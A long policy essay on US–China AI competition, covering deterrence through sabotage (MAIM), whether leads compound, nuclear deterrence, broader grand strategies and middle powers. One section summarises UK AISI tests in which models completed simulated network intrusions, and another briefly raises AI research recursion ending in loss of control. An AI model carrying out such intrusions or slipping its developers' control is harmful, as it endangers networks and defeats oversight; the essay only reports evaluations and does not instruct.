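In *Panda vs. Eagle* (2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, Brakel replied that cooperation with China would serve the American national interest much better. He also pointed to Aschenbrenner's forecast that the American government would take control of AGI development by 2028. The government had not done so by late 2026.

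### Deterrence in place of a sprint

Two months after his newspaper advertisement about winning "the AI war", Alexandr Wang co-wrote a more cautious strategy. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could be decisive, and write that it could give the first country to get it a "strategic monopoly". They also describe an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. If this made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year. The country that started it might then dominate the others or lose control of its own system.

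Either result would threaten every other great power, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect the others to intervene. They therefore argue against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which a congressional commission on China had recommended in 2024. Such a project would need huge sites that satellites could easily spot, and rivals would have strong reason to stop it before it succeeded. Aschenbrenner expects a lead to persuade China to negotiate, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect a visible bid for dominance to provoke sabotage.

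Their strategy has three parts. The best known is deterrence, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and modelled on Cold War mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance could spy on the project, then secretly sabotage its training runs, then disable its power or cooling with cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Since each side knows this, neither should make such a bid. To keep the arrangement stable, the three writers suggest that states explain these steps to one another and build data centres away from cities.

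The next part, nonproliferation, is aimed at terrorists and rogue states rather than China. Governments would track advanced chips somewhat as they track nuclear material, protect the trained parameters of powerful models from theft, and require safeguards against misuse. Competitiveness covers what a country does to stay strong in the meantime, such as making chips at home in case of a war over Taiwan, buying drones, and bringing AI into the armed forces. It also includes keeping society stable as machines take over work, which brings this version of the security case close to a grand strategy.

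*Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds deterrence worth considering, particularly if there were strong evidence that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, but it identifies two weaknesses. Sabotage would slow AI development without permanently stopping it, and if developers learned to protect their projects against cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney treats MAIM as a chain of claims about what great powers will fear and do, each of which needs its own support. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into permanent dominance. They argue that the impulse to sabotage exists whether or not anyone adopts their strategy, and that stabilising measures can make it less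 dangerous.

### What AI can already do in a conflict

The premise about military and cyber uses has the strongest evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, spread over about 20 machines. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the model starts without passwords and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from one machine to the next. AISI reported in 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

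Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. At that point no model had completed AISI's other simulation, an attack on an industrial control system. A newer version of Mythos then completed all of AISI's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

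Progress was also faster than the institute expected. AISI estimates the length of the cyber tasks that the best models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long human experts take to do them. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend too. In Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI's researchers say they cannot tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a new trend.

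These tests are good evidence about weakly defended networks, which are common, but much weaker evidence about a military command system. The simulated networks have no human defenders or defensive software, and AISI does not penalise a model for setting off alarms. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that the institute also said it had explicitly directed Mythos Preview to attack and had given it network access.

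The public evidence on military uses outside cyberspace is thinner and comes mostly from interested parties. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the company's fullest statement of the security case, says that the Chinese army is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic thinks a government could field a new targeting or swarm-control capability in weeks. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, written for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, doubts that America could move that fast. He notes that approving a model for secret military use can take more than 12 months, and cites reports that American planners used a 20-month-old model to prepare recent operations in Iran.

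Graylin takes this to mean that having the best model matters less than being able to put an adequate one to use. But he also says Chinese agencies face far fewer delays, which gives supporters of the security framing a reason for alarm. If China can use a new model sooner than America, a short Chinese lead would be worth more than an American lead of the same length.

### Whether a lead grows by itself

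If advantages in AI compound, a gap of months would become something larger. Anthropic argues that a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. As AI models do more of the research, better models also help to build their successors. The company believes America might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it closed the loopholes in its export controls and stopped Chinese firms from copying American models.

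AI companies report that their own models now write much of their code, but that doesn't mean progress has sped up by the same amount. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run, faster coding helps only a little. AISI, an independent body, has found shrinking doubling times, which is what one would expect if AI were accelerating AI research. But larger budgets and more chips could produce the same trend, and AISI's tests don't separate the causes.

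Rivals' progress is a better test, because compounding should make followers fall further behind. GPT-5.5 came out within weeks of Mythos Preview and scored 71.4 per cent on AISI's hardest individual cyber tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. The Decoder reported that the gap was within the margin of error. One American company had quickly lost its lead to another. AISI also found that open-weight models were closer to the best closed models in cyber skills than in 2025, when they lagged by 6 to 10 months, but it warned that this does not show how soon they will match Mythos Preview.

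Graylin puts the American lead over China at two to three months, down from 12 to 14, while Anthropic says it is at least several months. (The measurements are in the later comparison of the best models with the widest use.) By either estimate, years of growing help from AI have not yet widened the lead. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* concludes that neither country is likely to keep a decisive lead because Chinese firms follow so closely, though it doesn't rule one out.

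Anthropic replies that the gap stays small because China gets round the barriers. It names smuggled chips, data centres in Southeast Asia that Chinese firms rent, and distillation attacks, in which firms use thousands of fake accounts to collect an American model's answers and train their own models on them. Federal prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If these leaks explain the narrow gap, closing them might let the American lead compound. The argument can't be tested until somebody closes them, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in it because it sells the models that Chinese firms are copying. Graylin answers that laboratories everywhere distil one another's models, and that researchers in China now publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers.

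Compounding also has a problem that better enforcement wouldn't fix. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories use American models to speed up their own research. When a company sells access to its best model, rivals can gain some of that speedup even if they never obtain the model itself. To keep all of the benefit, the company would have to reserve the model for its own use and give up the revenue that funds the next one.

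### Whether any lead would be decisive

Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition, which requires "complete world domination", and observes that people who favour racing tend to use other words. Dario Amodei writes of "robust military superiority". A country could be militarily superior for decades without coming near world domination, so evidence for military superiority doesn't support claims of world domination.

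Graylin disputes the stronger claim. He says AI has no finishing line because it improves continuously and competitors can copy each step. He notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years and that software is harder to contain than fissile material, and he cites reports that unauthorised people had already gained access to Mythos. He adds that the first country to reach superintelligence could benefit militarily only by launching an untested, all-out attack before its rival caught up, and that the response would be devastating for both. An opinion article in *The Cipher Brief*, a national security publication, makes the same argument, but it repeats many of Graylin's figures, in places almost word for word, so it adds little independent support.

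Anthropic, surprisingly, agrees that there is no finishing line, so it calls the word "race" misleading and expects a continuing contest for advantage. Other defenders of the security view do not concede this. After Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told CNN that it does "not matter" which country gets there first, *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race*, an opinion article in the *Washington Examiner*, insisted that there is no second place. Nvidia wants to sell to China, which is a reason to discount Huang's remark but not a reason to accept the article's claim.

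Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to the claim that AI could be decisive. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and others, political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear powers would remain vulnerable to each other even with AGI. To disarm a rival, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all its weapons on the first attempt, with a plan it could never rehearse in reality. The defender could add decoys, move launchers at random, disconnect systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a country with a huge economic and conventional advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

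Aschenbrenner would say that Fearon underrates what billions of automated scientists could invent. Nobody can refute that today, because the inventions don't exist yet. But a defender needs only a few surviving warheads, so the attacker's plan has to work almost perfectly, which favours Fearon. A leader would also need remarkable confidence to risk a country's cities on the advice of a new AI system.

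Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that a false belief in AI's power could be as dangerous as the power itself. If Beijing feared that American AI was about to neutralise its missiles, it might attack first even though Fearon was right. Governments therefore have reason to take the prospect of a decisive advantage seriously and to avoid announcing that they are seeking one.

A more modest argument for the security framing is that a temporary lead could decide a crisis. Suppose China blockaded Taiwan during a three-month period when only one side could find hidden flaws in the other's power grids and ports. The lead would not have to last, because the crisis would end first. Anthropic makes this kind of argument when it says that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos first, the Communist Party would have been the first to have a tool for breaking into American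 infrastructure. Early access is valuable for defense too. With Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

Graylin partly accepts this. In the unlikely event of a direct conflict, he writes, some export controls might buy time to adapt at home, coordinate with allies and harden the armed forces. He mainly disputes the hope of permanent dominance. The claim about crises is much easier to believe than Bostrom's, but it justifies less. It supports measures that protect a few months' advantage in cyber and military AI, and it doesn't require anyone to treat the next model as decisive.

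The same disagreement lies behind Graylin's use of game theory. He says that Washington acts as if it were playing a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does best by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does. He prefers to see a game with many rounds, where reputation counts, and, for the commercial side of AI, a Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can each catch a hare alone but need each other to catch a stag. He casts America as a hunter chasing the stag, superintelligence, by itself. The comparison is weak there, since American firms may well be able to build superintelligence without Chinese help, though they probably can't manage its worldwide risks alone. In treating the game as having many rounds, he also assumes that no move can end it, which believers in a decisive advantage deny.

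### What China would do with a lead

Aschenbrenner admits he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions. He argues from its record, including the mass detention of Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong's freedoms and its threats against Taiwan, and from the lack of any check on its leader. His deeper worry is that AI could make a dictatorship permanent. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who might refuse an order, while robots would obey. Anthropic makes the same point about surveillance, which until now has been limited by the number of people available to watch, and cites the use of facial recognition and biometric data in Xinjiang.

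This is good evidence of how the party governs at home and of its aims towards Taiwan, but weaker evidence of whether China would try to dominate countries farther away. On that question, some writers rely on assertion instead. Manning (2025), in *AI Arms Race 01*, a newsletter from the American Security Project think tank, says that China justifies its technological push as reparation for past humiliation and that "there is no point at which this debt will be considered repaid". No evidence about China's plans could count against this claim.

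*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* comes closer to a test by considering what a party with unchallengeable power would want. It tentatively suggests that such a party might ease day-to-day repression a little because it would have less to fear, but notes that authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed control even when secure. Graylin adds that Chinese AI firms compete fiercely with one another and publish their models for commercial reasons, though he grants that the state can direct them when it sees a critical national interest. Beijing does see AI in security terms at least some of the time. In April 2026 it blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus, and The Business Times' *Why national security* says market forces alone cannot explain that decision.

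A supporter of the security framing needs to show only that China might coerce its neighbours if it had little to lose by doing so, not that it seeks to rule the world. China's behaviour towards Taiwan makes such coercion a reasonable fear.

### The price of denial, speed and secrecy

Denial has the clearest results. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's total AI computing output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, and says executives at Chinese laboratories call the shortage of chips their main constraint. Graylin agrees that controls on chipmaking equipment have slowed Chinese firms in the short run, but he believes they have also pushed China to develop its own chips, which will leave America with less leverage later. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on this goal years before the controls began. Both could be right, since the controls could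 have sped up an effort that was already under way.

Speed is harder to defend. Brundage and Kreps, who both contributed to the RAND collection, disagree about its dangers. Brundage argues that rivalry already makes companies cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences grow as AI becomes more capable. Kreps thinks the riskiest period is the long, uncertain stretch before AGI, when states misjudge one another, and that a quick and open race would shorten it. Her argument doesn't support a race that is both fast and secret, because secrecy adds to the uncertainty.

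Aschenbrenner and Anthropic reply that a close race causes the corner-cutting and that a long lead would stop it. A long lead helps only if the leader slows down. American companies race one another as well as China, so a firm that used part of the national lead to pause would risk losing its own place to another American company.

The benefits and harms also fall on different people. A policy can improve national security, the safety of one state, while damaging international security by making war among states more likely. An America that could disarm China at will might be safer in theory, but China would have a motive to strike before America gained that ability, and other countries would suffer the consequences. Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives for first strikes to be "tremendous" at the start. Superiority has not reliably let America set the rules, either. In 1998, at the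 height of its power, it could not prevent India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons.

A defender can answer that no world government exists to look after international security, that a president's duty is to American citizens, and that if one country must lead, the world is better off with a democracy. This is a fair answer to somebody who wants America to stop competing, but it doesn't address the objection that provoking a war would harm American citizens too. Hendrycks and colleagues are more convincing on this point because they count the rival's reaction among the plan's drawbacks.

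### What would have to be true

The most useful comparison is between how long a rival needs to catch up and how long a government needs to deploy a new capability. On Graylin's figures, the American lead of two or three months ends long before the Pentagon approves the model, so it is worth little. If America had the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for and could deploy in a few weeks, it would have a year or more of real superiority. The shorter deployment time is the more plausible one for cyber tools, which need no new factories and little troop training, but probably not for most other military uses.

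The strong form of the security framing requires much more. American laboratories would have to pull steadily away from their followers once the leaks were closed. The lead would have to be good enough to overcome a nuclear deterrent, or at least to make a rival's leaders believe that it could. If China held such a lead, it would have to be likely to exploit it in ways that America and its allies could not resist by other means, and rushing to prevent this would have to be less dangerous than letting it happen. A gap between American and Chinese models that kept widening over several releases would be evidence for the strong form, as would proof that AI could reliably track submarines at sea. Neither has appeared so far.

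The weaker form of the case assumes only that a short lead in AI is useful in a crisis and that China might cause such a crisis. AISI's results and China's conduct towards Taiwan make both assumptions fairly credible. A government that accepts them has good reason to control the most advanced chips, guard its laboratories and give its network defenders early access to new models. It does not yet have a reason to take over the AI companies or treat every other national goal as secondary.

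## What do the broader strategies propose?

A government that guards its chips and laboratories still has to decide what it wants AI to do for its workers, public services and allies. Aspen Digital, part of the American non-profit Aspen Institute, and Chatham House, a British think tank on international affairs, invited more than 50 officials, researchers and other people who influence policy to discuss this at meetings in London on 8 October 2024 and in Washington on 29 October. Aspen Digital's *Strategic Reorientation on A.I. Competition with China*, published in February 2025, summarises both meetings and presents the security framing alongside a broader one, which it calls grand strategy.

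They complained that American and British debate about AI competition dwelt on national security, trade and technical research. The organisers thought that an "overreliance on the securitization frame" might crowd out other ways of competing. (They use "securitization" more loosely than Wæver did, for the habit of seeing AI mainly as a security matter.)

They offer no example of a bill or a budget that lost out to a security measure, so the idea that security crowds out other policies is a suspicion. It's plausible, since officials have limited time and Congress can hold only so many hearings. But security language can also help other policies advance if, as Samm Sacks told Transformer, attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done in Washington.

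### Four values and the policies under them

In Washington, the organisers asked what domestic policies would make the United States more competitive in areas other than raw AI capability. The participants' answers fell under four values: equity, opportunity, liberty and global cooperation.

The discussion of equity was mostly about jobs. Workers who expect AI to replace them resist it, which slows its spread and the productivity gains that should follow. Participants therefore wanted stronger safety nets, retraining run jointly by government and companies, vocational courses, and grants to help small businesses use AI tools.

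Opportunity was about who gets to build things with AI. Participants recommended common standards for sharing data, support for open-source AI, and more publicly funded computing of the kind the National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot, offers researchers. They also wanted more visas for exceptional foreigners and affordable housing in places like Silicon Valley, which are now so expensive that they are losing the concentration of talent that made them productive.

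On liberty, some participants proposed a federal privacy law inspired by the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. It would keep Americans' data from foreign adversaries and increase trust in AI. Participants also wanted rules to keep markets fair, because the cost of compute, data and talent favours a few large companies, and a failure at one of them could spread through the system.

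Global cooperation meant treating democratic allies and poorer countries as equal partners, supporting their infrastructure and local innovation centres, and working through bodies such as the G7. The organisers also recommended making American open-weight models widely available, so that other countries had an alternative to cheap Chinese ones such as DeepSeek's.

Nearly all of these arguments depend on competition with China. The case for retraining, for example, is that retrained workers accept AI and that a country that uses more AI competes better. A strategist who cared only about national power could agree with every step. This probably made the proposals more persuasive in Washington, but it also makes them easier to rebut. If someone showed that cheaper housing near San Francisco did nothing for the contest with China, the argument as stated would fail, even though people there would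 still need homes. The organisers' own definition of grand strategy counts prosperity and social priorities among a country's long-term aims, so they could have defended the housing for its own sake, but they seldom made arguments of that kind.

The Washington meeting could not show that the broader framing is better than the security framing, because the organisers deliberately set security aside, reasoning that it was already being robustly debated elsewhere. So nobody weighed the proposals against the security case. American open-weight models, for example, might win friends abroad, but the Chinese army could download them too. Participants did notice one such conflict, that making data easier to share can speed up a rival's AI development, but they did not settle how open American data should be.

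The document is also only a summary of what invited people said. The London meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which nobody may reveal who said what, so a reader often can't tell how many people supported a proposal. The organisers don't rank the proposals or estimate their cost. The timing was also unlucky, because the Washington meeting took place a week before Donald Trump's election, and by the time the summary appeared he was back in office and removing AI rules.

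### What Britain could aim for

Britain is a middle power, which in this debate means a country with a developed economy and capable institutions but no companies at the frontier of AI. The organisers wrote that the country cannot outcompete China at developing AI. Britain's official policy towards China was to "cooperate, challenge, and compete", and some participants in London wanted to know what the "endgame" of competing was.

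One participant said Britain should stop thinking about racing and start "turning inward", beginning with its own social problems and asking which of them the public sector could handle better if it used AI well. This would require more adaptable institutions and carefully targeted investment, because Britain can't match China's spending on research. Participants thought safety and security concerns could build momentum for the work, but that too much securitisation might damage public trust.

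Participants wanted Britain to turn inward but also to join a "web of middle powers" that supply one another, since it is unlikely ever to make all its own chips. They pointed to ARM, the chip designer from Cambridge, as a model. They agreed that Britain attracts talented people but struggles to keep them, while China keeps more and more of its own. They also recalled the 2019 dispute over letting Huawei into Britain's 5G mobile networks, when Britain's own policy failings and outside pressure left the government with few options.

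The harder problem may be getting the parts of government to work together. According to the Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), a University of Cambridge essay, the British government invests in compute and research without arranging for public institutions to adopt the results. It picks promising industries but doesn't use public purchasing to give them their first customers. It has also chosen AI as an area where British companies should grow, while signalling that it will go easier on the dominant technology companies they would have to compete with.

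Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), co-written by three people who worked on the 2025 summary, describes Google's 2014 purchase of the London laboratory DeepMind, for more than $500 million, as a major strategic loss for Britain. At the time, people saw the sale as a vote of confidence in British AI. Whether it was a loss depends partly on whether DeepMind would have become so important without Google's money and computers, which nobody can know.

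### Three rival strategies

The American values discussed at the Washington meeting pointed towards domestic renewal, but other strategists who take a wide view of the rivalry reach different conclusions. In their CSIS essay of January 2026, Lonergan and Jensen recommend a strategy of restraint that seeks security through economic strength and doesn't treat Chinese AI as a threat to America's survival. They expect new networks of states, companies and sovereign wealth funds (government-owned investment funds) to do some of the work of traditional alliances, and they welcome Europe's wish to defend itself. They think the armed forces and the defence budget could both shrink if drones and software can replace enough soldiers and staff officers.

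The weak point of this strategy is its supply of chips and minerals. Lonergan and Jensen acknowledge that firms in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan have chipmaking skills that America can't easily bring home, and that China controls 98 per cent of the world's gallium and processes 90 per cent of its rare earths. They conclude that America should rely less on trade restrictions and more on good economic relations. They don't discuss what it should do if China blockaded or seized Taiwan. By then, if America had cut back its commitments abroad, it might be unable to protect the island its data centres depend on. They are franker about domestic politics, admitting that restraint appeals to economic nationalists whose tariffs and immigration limits would harm American AI.

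*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses "restraint" in another sense, to mean a policy of showing that America would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival, so that they have less reason to attack first. A government could do this while keeping all its alliances.

Jensen also co-wrote a far more ambitious strategy, CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* (2026), with Yasir Atalan. They want American companies to build the AI infrastructure other countries will rely on, including power plants, data centres, chips and models. The title refers to tokens, the small units of text, sound or images that an AI model takes in and produces. Jensen and Atalan treat tokens as the industrial output of data centres, and believe that whoever produces them most effectively will dominate the international system. One of their precedents is the Suez Canal. Britain opposed its construction but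 came to depend on it for trade, and in 1875 bought the Egyptian government's 44 per cent stake.

The proposed tools are mainly diplomatic and financial. The State Department would choose priority countries and lead negotiating teams from American embassies, while the Commerce Department put together groups of companies. Two government lenders, the Development Finance Corporation and the Export-Import Bank, would pay for power supplies, cables and data centres abroad and help American exporters with loans and insurance. A new programme answering to both the National Security Council and the National Economic Council would coordinate this work. One proposed regional cluster would combine Turkish construction companies, Azerbaijani energy and Armenian computing.

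In this strategy China is above all a rival supplier. It announced a $295 billion plan for AI infrastructure in 2026, its companies give away strong open-weight models, and Huawei offers governments from Brazil to Kenya a package of data centres, chips, software and training. Jensen and Atalan think a technically weaker chip can still win if it comes as part of an affordable package from a company that already knows the country's network and ministries. They warn that America will decline if it doesn't respond. Lonergan and Jensen also wanted economic networks, but did not object in principle to China building up its AI power. Jensen and Atalan don't mention the restraint essay or reconcile the two positions.

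The main weakness is the cost, which Jensen and Atalan don't estimate. The best customers for data centres are countries with money, energy or large populations, and American companies are already going there. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, says in *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment podcast, that the market will neglect many of the poorest countries. China will build the roads, ports and power supply as well, and subsidise them for political reasons. If America wants to compete in those countries, somebody will have to pay for projects that may never make a profit. The Caucasus cluster also depends on Turkey and Armenia staying on good terms, and they have only recently normalised relations.

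In *The AI Grand Bargain*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, Buchanan and Collins (2025) propose ways to preserve America's lead in AI and keep the technology from undermining democracy. Both men worked on technology policy in Biden's White House. They argue that private investment put American AI ahead, but that further progress needs things only the government can provide or make possible, starting with electricity. Anthropic estimated that American AI would need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, roughly what Argentina uses today. Companies that can't get it at home may build data centres in the Gulf, where a foreign government could shut them down. Buchanan and Collins also want the government to help companies protect their models from spies and to admit more foreign scientists. A study covering 2010 to 2021 found that foreign scientists made up 70 per cent of the top AI researchers in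 America.

In return, the companies would help the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use AI, explain the technology to officials and cooperate on safety testing. Buchanan and Collins point out that Britain and France invented the tank during the First World War, but Germany was the first to master its use. They see China as a more serious danger than the other two strategies do. China generates more than twice as much electricity as America and has linked its AI companies to its security apparatus. They say its one "devastating disadvantage" is that it cannot make advanced chips in large numbers, so they oppose relaxing export controls.

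They concede that grand bargains "often work better as tag lines than as policy", and they expect constant renegotiation as the technology changes. The larger difficulty is that the article proposes no way to hold a company to its side of the bargain. Once the government has approved the power lines and issued the visas, it can't easily reverse those decisions if a company proves unhelpful. Buchanan discloses that he advises AI companies, including Anthropic. Such companies would benefit from nearly everything the government is supposed to provide.

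On several practical questions, the three strategies would give a president conflicting advice.

| | Restraint | Tokenpolitik | Grand bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and chips | Fewer coercive measures against China | Stop chip smuggling and compete with Huawei abroad | Keep strict export controls on China |
| Other countries | Sources of chips, minerals and investment | Customers, and sites for American infrastructure | Partners on standards, but risky places to train advanced AI |
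| Rules for AI companies at home | Lighter, so that they can grow | Less duplication, while protecting privacy, competition and cybersecurity | More voluntary testing now, and stricter rules if grave dangers appear |

A grand-strategy framing, then, settles how wide a range of issues a government should consider, but not how dangerous China is or which aim comes first. Specialists had already run into this problem. *Strategy and Grand Strategy in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by the Institute for Global Politics in July, reported on a closed meeting at Columbia University whose participants included Lonergan, Jensen and Atalan. The participants found no consensus among the competing schools of American grand strategy and little work on how AI fits into any of them. They also thought that China's plans for AI had a much firmer basis.

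The three strategies contain little about the priorities of the Washington roundtable. All of them aim for national power or a national lead, and they include energy, immigration and foreign investment because these contribute to it. Buchanan and Collins discuss retraining only as something the government might have to pay for if AI took over much of people's work. The strategies broaden the means much more than the ends, so they are grand strategies mostly in the narrow sense.

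### What winning would mean

Chivvis and Kahl point out that Democrats and Republicans agree on competing with China but not on the goal. Kahl mentions the China hawk Matt Pottinger, who favours the Cold War approach of containing the rival and waiting for it to collapse. Kahl considers this infeasible and probably reckless. He wants America to stay secure, prosperous and in control of its own affairs while China continues to exist. Pottinger and Kahl might both support the same chip controls today, but they would disagree about when to lift them.

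Leicht, who had doubted earlier that year that Washington was really securitising AI, made a broader version of this point in AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025). Neither superpower, he wrote, has said clearly what would count as winning, because each is divided internally. He describes three competing ideas of victory, each implying a different export policy. A government that wants military superiority keeps its best AI from nearly everyone, including friendly countries that might leak it. One that wants economic dominance sells as much as it can, like an oil producer. One that wants to build a bloc sells AI on condition that the buyer stays away from the rival. In Leicht's view, the Biden administration's rules on chip exports followed the bloc-building idea, while Trump's AI Action Plan leaned towards economic dominance.

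This was still unsettled in 2026, when Jensen and Atalan complained that Washington's many programmes did not yet add up to a "theory of victory". The uncertainty matters to other governments. A country that depends on American models needs to know whether Washington sees it as a customer, an ally or a possible source of leaks, and Washington could change its mind after the country's hospitals and tax offices have come to rely on those models.

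### What third countries can do

Leicht describes what each kind of rivalry would require of middle powers. If both superpowers restrict access to their best AI, middle powers will have to choose a patron, make themselves indispensable to it and prove that they can keep secrets. If both sell their AI openly, a middle power needs only a steady source of income and may be able to deal with both sides. In the hardest case, America restricts its AI while China offers a cheaper, slightly weaker version to everyone. A country that took the Chinese offer could find years later that it needed the American models.

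Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports events that fit more than one of these worlds. In June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no way to check nationalities in real time, so it suspended the models for all users until the government lifted the controls. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains whose 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the European Union. According to the draft, signatories can't also take part in "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The likely target was a rival Chinese organisation for AI cooperation, which has 29 founding members. Kazakhstan had joined both that organisation and Pax Silica.

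Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would ever send the letter, so the draft is weak evidence of policy. Still, Brookings notes that it never names China, and its wording is broad enough to cover a project involving only Europe and Japan. A middle power might then have to give up independent plans that had nothing to do with China.

Chatham House describes four ways for a middle power to gain some control. It can specialise, as the Netherlands has with ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. It can align with one superpower, as the United Arab Emirates did when it traded money, energy and its location for access to American AI, though it will suffer if that superpower changes its priorities. It can share the expense with others, as European Union members do. Or it can hedge, as Japan does, by combining foreign systems with some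 of its own, which takes a lot of technical skill and may make every supplier suspicious. A country can combine these approaches, and Britain has used parts of several without settling on any.

Brookings prefers a form of sharing it calls modular sovereignty, in which middle powers would pool expensive work such as large training runs, and each would keep control over how it uses the results. It sees the best opportunities in power grids, hospitals, railways and other areas where buyers care as much about who controls the system as about its cost. Its most hopeful example is Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots and factories with money from 44 companies and organisations. But Noetra plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Washington would still have leverage over it.

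Money and politics are further obstacles. In February 2025 the European Union set a goal of 20 billion euros for AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres. When it opened the tender in July 2026, it offered up to 10 billion in public funding and hoped that private investors would supply at least 20 billion more. By comparison, five American companies may together spend more than $700 billion in 2026. Governments also find it hard to act together on principle. According to Oxford Political Review's *Beyond the Carney Moment* (2026), middle powers cooperate more easily when a particular industry stands to gain, and Canada's AI strategy names partners as different as Saudi Arabia, India and Japan. In an interview with the podcast host Tom Reed in June 2026, Leicht suggested that countries ask what will remain scarce if intelligence becomes abundant, and then try to own some of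 it.

A less expensive strategy is to let others build advanced AI. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting imported AI to their governments and economies. This is close to what "turning inward" meant in London, and it fits the theory that power comes more from using a technology widely than from inventing it. It would suit Britain, which has strong universities, a large financial sector and long experience of regulation. But it only works if the imports continue. Leicht and Ball recognise this but leave open what kind of contract or institution could guarantee access. Their paper came out in February 2026, four months before Anthropic's customers lost access.

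## Does power come from the best AI models or from the widest use of AI?

Leicht and Ball advise middle powers to import advanced AI and get good at using it. This advice makes most sense if countries gain more from using a technology widely than from inventing it. The best-known argument for that claim is in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), a book on three industrial revolutions by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. If he is right about AI, a government that judges its position by its best model is using the wrong measure. The strong form of the security framing is correct only if AI is an exception to Ding's argument.

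### Two theories of technology and power

Warnings about losing an AI race usually draw on an older theory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who wrote that great powers have historically become dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". A leading sector is a new, fast-growing industry, such as textiles in the First Industrial Revolution or chemicals in the Second. In this theory, the first country to develop such an industry earns something like a monopolist's profits and turns them into power. A reviewer for the IMF (2024) credits historians such as Paul Kennedy with popularizing this view.

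Ding is more interested in general-purpose technologies, which raise productivity in many sectors over decades. They keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and work in combination with other inventions. Electricity is the standard example. *Diffuse and Democratize* (Masoud 2026), an essay by a student fellow at Georgetown University's law school, recounts that American productivity jumped only decades after engineers built the dynamo, once factories had rearranged their work and workers had learned new skills. By then the dynamo was no secret, so having built the first one gave little advantage.

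On this theory, the country whose ordinary firms adopt the technology fastest pulls ahead. Ding attributes the difference between countries mainly to what he calls skill infrastructure, the schools and training that produce many competent engineers rather than a few brilliant scientists. In Britain during the First Industrial Revolution, mechanics' institutes gave night lectures to working people. In the late 19th century, Germany had the star chemists, but American firms applied basic chemical processes and machine tools across many more industries, and it was the United States that overtook Britain. On the Sinica Podcast, Ding said that leadership depends less on who can create "the most brilliant Silicon Valleys" than on who has the best channels for spreading what they invent.

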